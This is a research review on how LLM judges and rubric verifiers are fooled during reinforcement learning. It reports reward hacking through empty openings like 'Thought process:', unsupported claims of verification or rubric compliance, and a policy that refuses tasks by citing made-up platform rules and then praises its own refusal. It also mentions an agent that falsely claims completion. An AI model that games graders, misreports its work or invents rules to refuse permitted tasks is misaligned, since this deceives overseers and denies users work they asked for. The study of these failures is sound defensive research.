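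A verifier with access to the right record can still expose a false claim. *VeriCUA* (2026), a verifier for agents that use a computer, examines the machine itself after the agent finishes. In one published case, a user asked for one video, but the agent recorded three clips and claimed to have completed the task. *VeriCUA* found the extra clips in the device's media store, while both judges it was compared with passed the run.

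## Judges that hold the correct answer and still accept empty text

The judges of web agents had no reference answer, so they had to work out from the record whether the agent had done its task. A judge that has the reference answer only has to decide whether the response matches it. A response's claim to have been careful should then have no effect on the grade, so any effect is a grading error.

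### A policy that stopped answering

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* grew out of a failed training run. The researchers were training Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge, when the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. When they gave the trained policy 5,000 new questions, it answered 94% of them with only "Thought Process:", and most of the remaining replies were versions of "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge marked about 90% of these replies correct. The run used REINFORCE, an older method than GRPO, so this kind of collapse can happen without GRPO.

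The researchers then tested ten empty responses. Four were a blank space, a full stop, a comma and a colon. The other six were "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step.", "Solution", and the word for "solution" in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. The roughly 18,000 questions came from three mathematics datasets (GSM8K, MATH and AIME) and two general ones. None of the ten responses contains an answer, so every acceptance is a false positive.

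| Judge | Average FPR | Highest FPR for one response on one dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 76.9% | 92.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Omni-Judge | 14.3% | 54.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

Omni-Judge and General-Verifier are models trained to grade answers. The general-purpose judges had instructions to answer NO if a solution was unclear or incomplete. Judges also accept strings outside the original ten. When the researchers searched a large collection of sentences for similar ones, they found "Let's do this step by step.", which GPT-4o accepted on half of the GSM8K questions.

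The blank space is a useful baseline because it shows how often a judge accepts a response with no sign of any work. On AIME, Qwen2.5-72B accepted the blank 17.9% of the time and "Thought process:" 82.3% of the time. On GSM8K, GPT-4o accepted the blank 35.9% of the time, "Let's solve this problem step by step." 53.6% of the time and "Thought process:" only 21.1% of the time. On MATH, Claude 4 Sonnet accepted the blank more often than either phrase (57.7%, against 44.5% and 23.8%). Since some judges accept a blank about as often as a phrase that promises reasoning, a good part of these false positive rates isn't credit for apparent care.

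### Where the missing answer comes from

Larger judges did not reliably have lower false positive rates (FPRs). Within the Qwen2.5 family, the smallest model (0.5 billion parameters) had the lowest FPR, but its verdicts barely agreed with GPT-4o's on ordinary responses (a kappa of 0.10). The FPR rose at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 and 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion.

The researchers suggest that the largest models solve the question themselves and then compare their own answer, rather than the response, with the reference. They had sometimes seen Claude 4 do this. To test the idea, they removed the question from the prompt, leaving the judge only the response and the reference. Qwen2.5-72B's average FPR fell from 87.6% to 0.0% on GSM8K and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH. On NaturalReasoning, a set of open-ended questions, it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, so the explanation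 can't account for every case.

This seems to contradict Zhou's finding that a judge rejects more wrong answers if it first commits to its own answer. But Zhou's judge had no reference, so its own answer gave it something to compare the response with. A judge that has a reference and also writes its own answer must keep track of three answers (the reference, its own and the response's) and can compare the wrong two.

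A judge can also fill in the missing answer. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the question asks for $\frac{1}{10} + \frac{2}{20} + \frac{3}{30}$, the reference is 0.3 and the response is a single opening brace. In its reasoning, the judge describes the response as the set {0.3}, argues that a one-element set is equivalent to its element, and accepts the response.

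*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* reports mixed results from asking judges to reason before their verdict and taking the majority of five verdicts. Qwen2.5-72B's average false positive rate fell from 66.8% to 50.9%, but Qwen2.5-7B's rose from 12.6% to 40.4%. On GSM8K, the smaller model's rate rose from 12.8% to 87.6%. This increase would make sense if the reasoning step led the model to solve the question as well as grade the answer.

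Both mechanisms require a response that gives no answer. "x = 3. Substituting back confirms the answer" gives a number that contradicts the reference, so the rates in the table are probably much too high for a full wrong solution that ends with a claimed check. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifier errors, cites results consistent with this. Tokens chosen by searching a judge's own output distribution pushed the FPR above 90% on 22 of 24 judge-dataset pairs. Realistic appended tokens produced FPRs between 27.5% and 58% on Llama-based judges and at most 23% on judges based on Qwen and Gemma.

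### Training a judge to reject openings

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* repairs the problem by adding 20,000 negative examples to an existing set of 160,000 graded responses. The researchers sampled 20,000 questions from that set, had GPT-4o-mini write a step-by-step solution to each, and kept only the first sentence, such as "To solve the problem, we need to find the sets A and B". They labeled these sentences NO and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on all 180,000 examples to make Master-RM-7B. None of the ten test strings appeared among the added examples.

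An earlier judge, Multi-sub RM, uses the same base model and the same 160,000 examples but not the extra 20,000, so comparing the two shows the benefits and drawbacks of adding those examples. VerifyBench is a public test of reference-based grading with human labels.

| Judge | Average FPR on empty responses | Kappa with GPT-4o | Kappa with humans | VerifyBench accuracy | VerifyBench-Hard accuracy |
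|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.6% | 0.85 | 0.80 | 89.1% | 80.2% |
| Multi-sub RM | 1.1% | 0.91 | 0.91 | 95.0% | 82.5% |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.1% | 0.91 | 0.90 | 94.5% | 84.4% |

Ordinary accuracy barely changes. It falls by half a point on VerifyBench and rises by two points on the harder version, and agreement with humans on 500 responses differs by 0.01. Most of the drop in average FPR came from the ordinary examples. The added examples mattered more for the worst case, which fell from 11.5% to 2.9%. The labels on the original 160,000 examples came from Qwen2.5-72B, which itself accepts two thirds of empty responses. Presumably few of the responses it labelled were empty, so this weakness had little effect on the labels.

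The negative examples added to Master-RM-7B's training data are all solution openings, and the researchers leave phrases from the end of a solution, including signs of self-verification, to future work. The model's near-zero false positive rate therefore gives no direct evidence about how it handles claims like "I verified this". *Before the Model Learns the Bug* points out that a measured false positive rate of zero applies only to the cases someone generated.

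### Responses that claim to be correct

Huang and colleagues wrote 13 families of empty or manipulative responses and tested them on 471 mathematics problems, picking one string at random from each family for each problem. One family, which they call answer explanation, includes a claimed check. It has three strings. One is a statement that the answer is correct, followed by "I verified this by checking step by step". Another is an affirmation of the answer followed by an unfinished mathematical reason. The last is "Correct. This can be proven by applying the following theorems", with no theorems after it.

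The string about checking step by step is an unsupported claim that appears alone, without an answer. The table compares the acceptance rate for this family of strings with the rates for one-word verdicts, such as "Correct" or "True", and for single symbols.

| Judge | Answer explanation | One-word verdict | Lone symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 77.9% | 12.7% | 44.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 61.6% | 5.9% | 29.7% |
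| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 42.9% | 1.3% | 22.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 37.8% | 0.2% | 18.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 16.6% | 0.0% | 2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.6% | 0.0% | 8.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% |

Judges that almost never accepted the bare word "Correct" often accepted a sentence that hinted at a reason for it. These sentences are also longer, so length may explain some of the gap, but the appearance of a reason also seems to make judges more likely to accept the text.

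Huang and colleagues report rates by family of strings, so the rate for "I verified this" can only be bounded. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B accepted strings in this family 77.9% of the time on average. If the three strings were drawn equally often, it accepted the claimed check at least 34% of the time, even if it always accepted the other two. Lyu and colleagues later measured this judge's rate for the string about theorems at 90%, which raises the minimum to about 44%. Qwen2.5-72B's family average was zero, so it accepted none of the three strings on any problem.

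That result seems inconsistent with the same model's 66.8% in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, but different prompts probably explain the gap. Huang and colleagues left the question out for their general-purpose judges and told them to reject nonsensical answers. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, leaving the question out also nearly eliminated Qwen2.5-72B's errors on mathematics. Neither study gave a large general-purpose judge the claimed check together with the question, the setting in which large judges have done worst.

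Judges can respond differently to an opening such as "Thought process:" and a claimed check such as "I verified this", so the much larger evidence on openings can't replace testing a judge on claimed checks. With the same prompt template, Qwen2.5-7B accepted "Thought process:" on 86% of the problems in Lyu and colleagues' audit. Its average for the answer-explanation family, which includes the claimed check "Correct. This can be proven by applying the following theorems", was 7.6%, so it can't have accepted that check on more than about 23%. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B showed the opposite pattern, accepting the same claimed check about twice as often as "Thought process:".

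### Auditing a judge before training

A judge may accept a claim that never comes up in training because the policy doesn't write it. Lyu and colleagues tried to predict which accepted text a policy would exploit first. They took Huang and colleagues' 13 families, added openings such as "Thought process:" as a fourteenth, and chose one string to represent each. The list includes fake system notices, instructions to the grader, random characters and verdicts in HTML.

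Two of the strings, the line about theorems and "After analyzing this problem with my advanced algorithms, the answer is correct.", assert correctness and give some reason for it. A third, "After careful analysis: Final Decision: Yes", claims some analysis and imitates the grader's verdict. "I verified this by checking step by step" appeared only in a side analysis that averaged over whole families of strings, because the main audit used only the most frequent string in each family.

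The audit measures the share of the 471 problems on which each of seven judges accepts the string. It also samples the starting policy 16 times on each of 250 problems and counts how often the policy writes each kind of text. Multiplying these two rates together and then by 256, the number of responses in a training step, gives the string's exposure.

The untrained policy wrote these texts only 19 times in 174,760 responses. Lyu and colleagues therefore fine-tuned it on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with some replaced by the texts. In the main runs, each text made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and they rotated these shares between runs so that a text's frequency did not depend on how readily judges accepted it. They then trained the policy for 300 steps with the judge as the only source of reward. They counted a text as exploited once its share of wrong, accepted outputs had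 risen by at least five percentage points in two evaluations in a row.

Of 36 main runs, 12 ended in exploitation. In all 12, the text exploited first had the highest exposure, which is the false positive rate (FPR) multiplied by frequency. That text also had the highest FPR in six runs and the highest frequency in two. In five runs, other texts had the highest FPR and the highest frequency. The 12 runs share only three starting policies, so they are not fully independent. Six further runs, each with its own starting policy, tested whether exposure predicted which text was exploited first when FPR and frequency favored different texts.

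Four of those six involved claims of correctness, with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B as the judge. In one, the starting policy wrote the "advanced algorithms" line in 2.13% of its responses and the judge accepted it 61% of the time. It wrote the theorems line in 0.59%, and the judge accepted that 90% of the time. The exposures are

$$256 \times 0.0213 \times 0.61 \approx 3.3 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 256 \times 0.0059 \times 0.90 \approx 1.4.$$

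The policy exploited the "advanced algorithms" line first, at step 60, as exposure predicted. In a repeat with another seed, it exploited the same line first, at step 50, but the theorems line followed at step 70 and had replaced it by the end. Exposure describes only the starting policy, and a line's advantage changes as the policy does. Once most answers in a group use the "advanced algorithms" line, which the judge accepts 61% of the time, the theorems line still beats the group's average because the judge accepts it 90% of the time.

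In the other two runs, the policy also wrote a fake system notice, somewhat more often than the theorems line at first, but the judge accepted the notice only 30% of the time. By the end of both runs, the theorems line was the more common of the two. So reinforcement learning can make unsupported claims of correctness more common when the policy already writes them in 1% or 2% of its responses and the judge accepts most of them.

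The audit also helped guide repairs. Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with a rule blocking one text, and used exposure to predict in advance which text the policy would exploit. They were right in three of the four. Blocking the text with the highest FPR didn't change which text the policy exploited in either run where they tried it. Blocking the exploited text itself delayed exploitation by only 10 or 20 steps before the policy switched to another text.

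### High accuracy on ordinary responses

Lyu and colleagues tested the seven judges on 1,000 of the policy's own responses. Six had a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on correct and wrong responses) between 0.93 and 0.99. Empty texts occurred naturally at a rate of 19 in 174,760, so a sample of 1,000 would contain about 0.1 of them on average. The judges could therefore accept every empty text without any visible loss of accuracy.

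A judge's score is a poor guide to how often it accepts empty text. xVerify-0.5B scored 0.985 and accepted each of the 14 strings on at most 0.4% of problems. Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.987 but accepted a lone brace on 69% of problems and "Thought process:" on 86%.

Training then changes the responses that the judge has to grade, so its accuracy can fall even though the judge itself stays the same. R1-Distill-Verifier, a small judge that Huang and colleagues fine-tuned for grading, scored 0.979 and accepted the lone brace on 63% of problems. If it accepts 98% of correct responses and 2% of ordinary wrong ones, and training has turned 90% of the wrong responses into lone braces, its FPR is $0.1 \times 0.02 + 0.9 \times 0.63 \approx 57\%$ and its balanced accuracy is about 0.71.

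Huang and colleagues saw something similar with the same judge. Fine-tuning had made it more accurate than its base model, raising recall from 0.49 to 0.62 and precision from 0.68 to 0.73 on answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. After about 450 training steps, the policy began to exploit the fine-tuned judge, while a run with the less accurate base model did not show this problem. They also trained against a larger xVerify model, which gives its verdict without writing out its reasoning first, and its rewards stayed within 0.004 of those GPT-4o would have given. They suggest that a misleading response can steer a judge's written reasoning.

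### Why some accepted text goes unused

The base model in that comparison accepted many of Huang and colleagues' test strings but still escaped exploitation. This may be because it accepted such strings less often than the fine-tuned judge. In Lyu and colleagues' audit, the base model accepted the lone brace on 13% of problems and "Thought process:" on 37%, compared with 63% and 61% for the fine-tuned judge. In runs on hard problems with the same starting policies, the policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the base model in one.

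The policy adopts a text only if that text is rewarded regularly. The texts it adopted had appeared in 234 to 804 rewarded responses before exploitation registered, and in the main runs it adopted no text with an exposure below 1.92. At natural frequencies, the exposure would have been under 0.03 even if the judge had accepted everything. In one run without the added strings, the policy wrote only five such responses in 76,800, and no exploitation followed. These results all come from a single 1.5-billion-parameter policy trained for 300 steps, so a longer run or a larger policy might behave differently.

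Texts also compete with each other, and nine that had enough exposure on hard problems lost to another text with more. Others fail because the judge accepts them hardly more often than an average response, so they have almost no advantage over the rest of their group. This explains the one wrong prediction in the blocking test. The prediction, based on exposure, was the fake system notice, but the judge accepted that notice on 30% of problems and already accepted 26% of the starting policy's responses.

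Newer judges accept fewer of the strings. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, released in 2026, accepted the lone brace on 84.7% of problems, "Thought process:" on 3.2%, and almost nothing else. Qwen3.8-27B accepted "Thought process:" on 1.5% and the word "True" on 0.4%. It always rejected the other strings, including all the claims of correctness.

No policy in these studies discovered claimed checks on its own. The texts that policies did find were openings in one case and lone symbols and gibberish in the other. Lyu and colleagues' detectors were very unlikely to catch claimed checks at the end of real solutions, because they treat any response with a boxed answer or real mathematical work as an ordinary attempt. Adding "I verified this" to a solution would also have earned no reward, because the judge received only the contents of the box.

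## Policies trained against rubrics and judges that write "all instructions are followed"

Many tasks, such as writing an invitation to a child's birthday party, have no single right answer to compare with, so a rubric verifier has to read the whole response. A sentence saying that the response meets every criterion could sway all of the verifier's decisions at once, and some policies have learned to write one. Such a sentence can't increase the policy's reward when the judge reads only the final answer.

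### Claims that every instruction was followed

He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdvancedIF*, used this kind of reward to train Llama 4 Maverick to follow complicated instructions. Each prompt came with a rubric of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the response recommends five to eight hikes. The verifier answered all $d$ questions, and the policy received

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if all } d \text{ answers are yes,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

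He et al. report that in early experiments, the policy began to add sentences like "all instructions are followed" and "this is a perfect response that meets all requirements!" that misled the verifier into giving undeserved rewards.

Both sentences state the result that a check would have produced, but unlike the similar claim "I verified this," neither mentions a check.

How much such a sentence raises the reward depends on the reward rule. Suppose a response fails $m$ of its $d$ criteria, and a claim of success gets each failed criterion past the verifier with probability $q$, independently of the others. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the claim raises the expected reward from 0 to $q^m$. If the reward were the share of criteria met, the claim would add $qm/d$. With seven criteria and $q = 0.3$ (both invented), a response with one failure gains 0.30 under the first rule and 0.04 under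 the second. A response with three failures gains 0.03 and 0.13. The all-or-nothing rule therefore rewards the claim most when a response fails only a few criteria. The verdicts are probably not independent, though, because the verifier judges the whole list in one pass and may accept a blanket claim for every item if it accepts it for one. He and colleagues compared the two rules by benchmark score (58.1 for all-or-nothing, 53.6 for the share), which doesn't measure how many claims each rule produced.

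### A better verifier and two extra criteria

He et al. made two changes. First, they trained the verifier. Human annotators had judged responses criterion by criterion, giving a reason for each verdict. Llama 4 Maverick learned to imitate these evaluations on about 5,000 prompts, then was trained by reinforcement learning on about 14,000 more, with a reward for matching the human verdicts. On held-out human labels, its F1 score rose from 0.515 to 0.656 after the first stage and 0.728 after the second, compared with 0.723 for OpenAI's o3-mini.

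F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it doesn't show which kind of error became rarer. A verifier whose precision and recall were both 0.728 would still be wrong about more than a quarter of the criteria it passed. The held-out labels also measure performance on responses in general, so they provide little evidence about performance on responses that contain self-praise.

The second change added two criteria to every rubric. The response must be clean, without "weird artifacts such as very verbose self-evaluation", and its last sentence must be complete. Under the all-or-nothing rule, a response gets no reward if the verifier detects self-evaluation in it. If the reward were the share of criteria met, self-evaluation would fail only one of the $d + 2$ criteria, and a claim that led the verifier to accept two failed criteria would still increase the reward.

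He and colleagues write that the added criteria "fully address this issue in our experiments", though elsewhere in the paper they say more cautiously that the criteria "effectively mitigate" the problem. When they trained without the criteria as an ablation, the self-evaluation came back. They compared the two runs only qualitatively, printing one example from each and giving no frequencies.

In one printed example, a teacher asks for up to five jokes about numbers for a kindergarten class and wants about half of them to mention fruit or vegetables. Without the added criteria, the policy follows most of the jokes with a note that they meet the requirements. It then writes "I've made sure that" the jokes mention the right numbers and that "about half of them discuss fruits and vegetables". In fact, four of the five do. It also writes that a revised second joke now mentions the number 3 explicitly,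 although the original joke already asked what has 3 apples. "I've made sure" is a claimed check, and it is the closest any of the printed outputs comes to "I verified this".

With the added criteria, the policy writes five jokes and no commentary. All five mention fruit or vegetables, so this response breaks the instruction slightly more than the earlier one did.

A second pair of examples compares the trained verifier with the untrained one. The user asks for an invitation with only five exclamation marks. The policy trained against the untrained verifier writes one with 14, adds "Total of 5 exclamation points used", and then rewrites the invitation repeatedly. The policy trained against the trained verifier writes a single invitation with ten exclamation marks and makes no claim about it. In both pairs, the self-assessment disappeared but a violation remained. Two pairs are too few to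 establish how common this is, but they show that a response without self-praise isn't necessarily better.

The benchmark results in He et al. leave the same question partly open. Training raised the model's score on their own benchmark, where o3-mini judges the responses, from 51.4 to 58.1. On IFEval, where scripts check whether responses follow the instructions, the score rose only from 89.9 to 90.0, although the model had little room to improve.

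Moonshot used a similar prohibition when training its Kimi K2 model. DigitalOcean's overview of the model lists "no initial praise, no justification" among the rules for tasks without verifiable answers. The second rule presumably stops a response from arguing for its own quality, whether briefly or at length. *How Kimi K2 RL'ed Qualitative Data to Write Better* (2025) explains that another instance of Kimi K2 applied the rubrics to pairs of responses, so the same model wrote and judged. The rule suggests that Moonshot had met or expected self-justifying responses, but it doesn't show how often they occurred.

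### How common the claims become

In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) report the frequencies that *AdvancedIF* lacks. They trained small models to answer science questions from the RubricHub dataset, with Qwen3-32B as the rubric verifier. The verifier returned true or false for each criterion, without an explanation.

Before reinforcement learning, the policies learned from a larger teacher model that had access to the rubric. In one version, they imitated the teacher's complete responses (supervised fine-tuning). In the other, they wrote their own responses and learned to match the teacher's probabilities for each next word or word fragment (on-policy distillation). Wang and colleagues then trained both versions with the same kind of rubric reward and searched the responses for phrases that mention the rubric or describe the response as correct, well structured or long enough.

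After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, the search flagged 75.2% of responses from the policy that started with fine-tuning and 1.7% from the one that started with distillation. The flagged share for the first policy grew steadily during training. Since the search also catches harmless remarks about structure or length, 75.2% isn't the share of responses with false claims.

One prompt asked for the derivation of a Boltzmann distribution, a formula from statistical physics, under a constraint on how close particles can be. The fine-tuned policy wrote that the distribution "is derived", that the answer was at least 7,000 words long, and that "The response meets the rubric criteria." It described a derivation instead of giving one, and the verifier awarded it full marks. The other policy wrote out formulas and got 0.648. The claim about length should have been easy to refute, because 7,000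 English words take up roughly 9,000 tokens and the verifier could read only 8,192 by default, including the rubric.

To see how much of the score depended on such text, Wang and colleagues had Qwen3-32B grade the flagged responses again. This time, it was not to give credit for claims of correctness or compliance alone, and it had to quote supporting text for the content it credited. The average score of the fine-tuned policy fell from 0.830 to 0.404. Only the flagged responses could lose marks, so each of them lost about

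$$\frac{0.830 - 0.404}{0.752} \approx 0.57$$

on average. Nearly all of the fall came from the verifier's own new verdicts, and a script that checked its quotations took off only another 0.02.

This does not cleanly measure $\Delta$, the effect of the claim itself, because Wang and colleagues left the claims in the text and changed the grader's instructions. A demand for quotations would probably lower the scores of some honest responses too. The distilled policy's score fell only from 0.894 to 0.889 because just 1.7% of its responses were flagged, and those lost about 0.3 each. A better control would have applied the strict instructions to every response, flagged or not.

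Wang and colleagues did that on separate held-out questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and got less dramatic results. The policies that began with fine-tuning scored 0.682 with 3 billion parameters and 0.815 with 7 billion, compared with 0.735 and 0.829 for distillation. These scores may come from other points in training, and GPT-4o-mini was told to withdraw credit only in clear cases. Still, they are a reason not to treat 0.404 as a measure of the true quality of the fine-tuned policy's answers.

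The claims probably originated with the teacher, which had the rubric and was told to maximize the score without mentioning the rubric or the scoring. Wang and colleagues suggest that some of its responses still claimed compliance, and that the student learned to imitate these claims, which reinforcement learning then amplified. This fits the audits of judges that hold a reference answer, in which training spread a text only if it occurred often enough and the judge accepted it often enough. The explanation remains a conjecture because Wang and colleagues don't report how many of the teacher's responses contained claims.

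By step 600, the reward could do little to reverse the policy's habit of claiming derivations it hadn't written. In 41.2% of the groups of eight responses to the same prompt, all eight received full marks. GRPO assigns zero advantage when all scores in a group are equal, so apart from length penalties, those groups no longer trained the policy to prefer an answer that contained a derivation over one that only claimed to.

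### Verifier errors and gaps in the rubric

A policy can gain a misleading score because the verifier credits a criterion that the response doesn't meet, or because the rubric rewards the wrong things even when the verifier applies it correctly. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) measured these two problems separately.

The study trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on medical and science questions, using GPT-4o-mini as a weak training verifier and GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one. A panel of three newer models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same responses against the same rubrics, for evaluation only. Only the grader differs, so if the training verifier's score rises and the panel's does not, the difference comes from the verifier.

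The main measure, the exploitation rate, is based on criteria that the training verifier credits at one checkpoint but did not credit at the previous one, 25 training steps earlier. It is the weighted share of these new credits that all three panel members reject.

| | GPT-4o-mini, medical | GPT-4o-mini, science | GPT-OSS-120B, medical | GPT-OSS-120B, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel's majority before training | 82.9% | 75.8% | 92.1% | 92.1% |
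| Criteria credited against the panel's majority, as a share of all criteria | 10.3% | 19.8% | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| Exploitation rate during training | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The figures in the second row, which Mahmoud and colleagues call false positive rates, must be shares of all criteria, because they add up to 100% with the agreement and the false negatives. The FPR as used here would be higher.

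A rising exploitation rate doesn't by itself prove that the policy is getting better at fooling the verifier. A verifier that makes random errors will always produce some false new credits. If it produces 60 at each checkpoint while real improvements fall from 100 to 30, the rate rises from 38% to 67% even though the policy is no better at fooling it. Random errors don't fully explain these results, because at a constant rate they would not push a score up, and GPT-4o-mini's own scores kept climbing while the panel's levelled off. On HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, the policy trained against GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained against GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at its last checkpoint.

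Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 describe why the weak verifier gave each of 53,447 false credits, then grouped the descriptions. The verifier gave credit when only part of a multi-part criterion was met in 36.0% of the cases, treated something absent or unstated as present in 34.6%, and accepted something merely related in 29.4%. The strong verifier made about a seventh as many errors, in nearly the same proportions.

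None of these groups is for self-assessment, which Mahmoud and colleagues mention only when citing He and colleagues. If a response falsely claimed to have checked a dose, and the verifier credited a criterion that required the check, the error would probably fall into the second group, along with many errors unrelated to such claims. The descriptions record how the verifier failed but may omit a sentence in the response that caused the failure. The study therefore doesn't show whether claimed checks occurred.

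The second source of misleading scores remained with the stronger verifier. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical policy trained against GPT-OSS-120B with the model it started from. The three panel models chose the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but chose the original model on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it. On seven-point scales, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

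Mahmoud and colleagues trace this to the criteria in the rubrics. Criteria that reward a response for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that require the judge to establish that something is true, or that forbid something, carried 8.6%. Training raised satisfaction of the first kind from 27.6% to 42.5%, but satisfaction of the second kind fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. They caution that this is a correlation and that they trained each setup only once.

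An unbacked claim can exploit either a verifier error or a flaw in the rubric, depending on how the criterion is worded. If the criterion is "the response checks its result", a verifier that gives credit for the claim alone has made a mistake. That credit is correct if the criterion is "the response states that the result has been checked", and even a better verifier would give it. The claims in *AdvancedIF* exploit verifier errors, since no criterion required the response to call itself perfect.

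Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning sign that needs no panel. They sample responses from the policy with the rubric in its prompt, then measure how much less likely the same responses become when the rubric is removed. This gap narrows as the policy learns the behavior the rubric describes. It followed the panel's score closely in all four runs (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97), and under the weak verifier it stopped narrowing when real progress stopped. It is less certain that the gap would reveal claimed compliance. A policy that can see the rubric may itself write "this response meets all the criteria", as Wang and colleagues suspect their teacher does. If the policy then learned to write the same sentence without the rubric, the gap would narrow and this would be counted as progress.

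### Judges that reason before they score

The verifier in Wang and colleagues' study gave its verdicts without visible reasoning. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested whether a judge that reasons first is harder to fool. They had gpt-oss-120b, their standard of quality, score responses to general user requests from 0 to 9, then trained smaller Qwen3 models to predict its scores. Some of these judges learned to give only a score, and others learned to reproduce gpt-oss-120b's reasoning first. The researchers then trained three small policies against each judge.

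Policies trained against judges that gave a score immediately came to earn almost the maximum from them, while the policies' scores from gpt-oss-120b rose for a time and then fell. Larger judges only delayed this failure. Giving a judge a rubric written by gpt-oss-120b for each prompt didn't prevent it.

For policies trained against the reasoning judges, scores from gpt-oss-120b kept rising, slowly at first and then quickly after 700 to 1,000 steps. This was a success by the study's own standard, and Liu and colleagues then read the outputs.

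In one example, a user asked for at least 350 words on the habits a person should change to become successful. The policy, trained from Llama-3.1-8B, refused, citing a "platform policy". It then marked the end of the response and added the comment "This response correctly refused the task, gave a clear reason, and offered alternatives." Next it listed rules it had made up against essays, personal development plans and text of any specified length, followed by more statements that the refusal was right. Liu and colleagues inspected 100 of this policy's outputs by hand and found the same strategy throughout.

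So the high-scoring outputs did contain self-assessments. The comment is a favorable verdict on the response, supported only by a rule that the policy made up. It includes no claim that anyone verified anything, but it reads like the conclusion of a review. The marker before it may strengthen this effect by making the review look like someone else's. Brown and colleagues' false notes were likewise more effective when they didn't look like the agent's own text.

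The self-assessment's contribution is unknown because the outputs combine it with a refusal, a fake ending and an invented policy, and Liu and colleagues did not remove these one at a time. A judge may accept the refusal because of the invented policy alone.

The strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge that wasn't used in training. On the creative writing part of the Arena-Hard benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred this policy's outputs to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time, which placed an 8-billion-parameter model above Gemini 2.5. On the benchmark's harder prompts, the policy scored 39.1%. A policy trained with a judge that compares two responses did well on both parts (90.8% and 86.2%). Its outputs contained invented requirements that they met and repeated claims that they were good. GPT-4.1 tended to treat the invented requirements as the user's own and marked down the other response for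 ignoring them.

A judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b on ordinary responses predicted little of this. A 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning scored 87.8 out of a perfect 100 for agreement, yet policies exploited it in ways that gpt-oss-120b could detect. A 4-billion-parameter judge with reasoning scored 85.9, and the Llama policy trained against it learned to fool gpt-oss-120b too. Perhaps a judge that imitates gpt-oss-120b's reasoning also inherits its weaknesses, so a policy trained against that judge learns what gpt-oss-120b will accept.

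### A judge that sees only the answer

One defense is to hide the commentary from the judge. Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) did this in *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, in an experiment where a fixed copy of the starting model, Qwen2.5-7B, judged the policy's answers. The task was Countdown, which requires combining given numbers to reach a target. With 2, 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 19, one solution is $(7 \times 3) - 2$. The judge received only the text inside the answer tags, without the reasoning before it. A program also checked whether the answers were correct, but the policy never received its verdicts.

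Simonds and colleagues tried four prompts for the judge, from a simple one to a detailed one designed to reduce false acceptances. They tracked the true negative rate, the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects (1 minus the FPR). This rate approached its maximum early in training under all four prompts. It later dropped substantially under the three less explicit prompts, as the policy found answers that the judge wrongly accepted. It stayed high under the most explicit prompt, and the policy trained with that prompt improved by about 20%, as much as a policy rewarded by the program.

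The exploits used "deceptive formatting and misleading calculations". A misleading calculation might look like $(7 + 3) \times 2 = 19$ (an invented example), which gives a false result where the judge should compute the true one. This is close to an unbacked claim, since the policy uses the equals sign to assert that the expression reaches the target. Hiding the reasoning from the judge doesn't fully prevent such assertions, because the policy can put them in any field the judge reads.

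In another experiment, GPT-4o as the judge was less sensitive to the prompt and resisted these attempts. That experiment used integration problems, which could explain part of the difference. Even an unreliable judge can be useful. When Qwen2.5-7B judged its own answers to simple integration problems, it accepted roughly 10% of the wrong ones, and this share rose slowly, yet the policy kept getting better at integration.

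### Whether penalties select for subtler claims

The criterion in *AdvancedIF* penalizes self-evaluation that the verifier detects. If a subtler claim goes undetected and still improves the verdicts on other criteria, training should favor it over both open self-praise and making no such claim.

The all-or-nothing reward makes the trade-off easy to calculate. Let $p$ be the share of responses that would pass without a claim, $\delta$ the chance that the verifier flags the claim, and $Q$ the chance that an unflagged claim carries a failing response past every other criterion. If all responses include the claim, the average reward changes by

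$$(1 - p)(1 - \delta)Q - p\delta.$$

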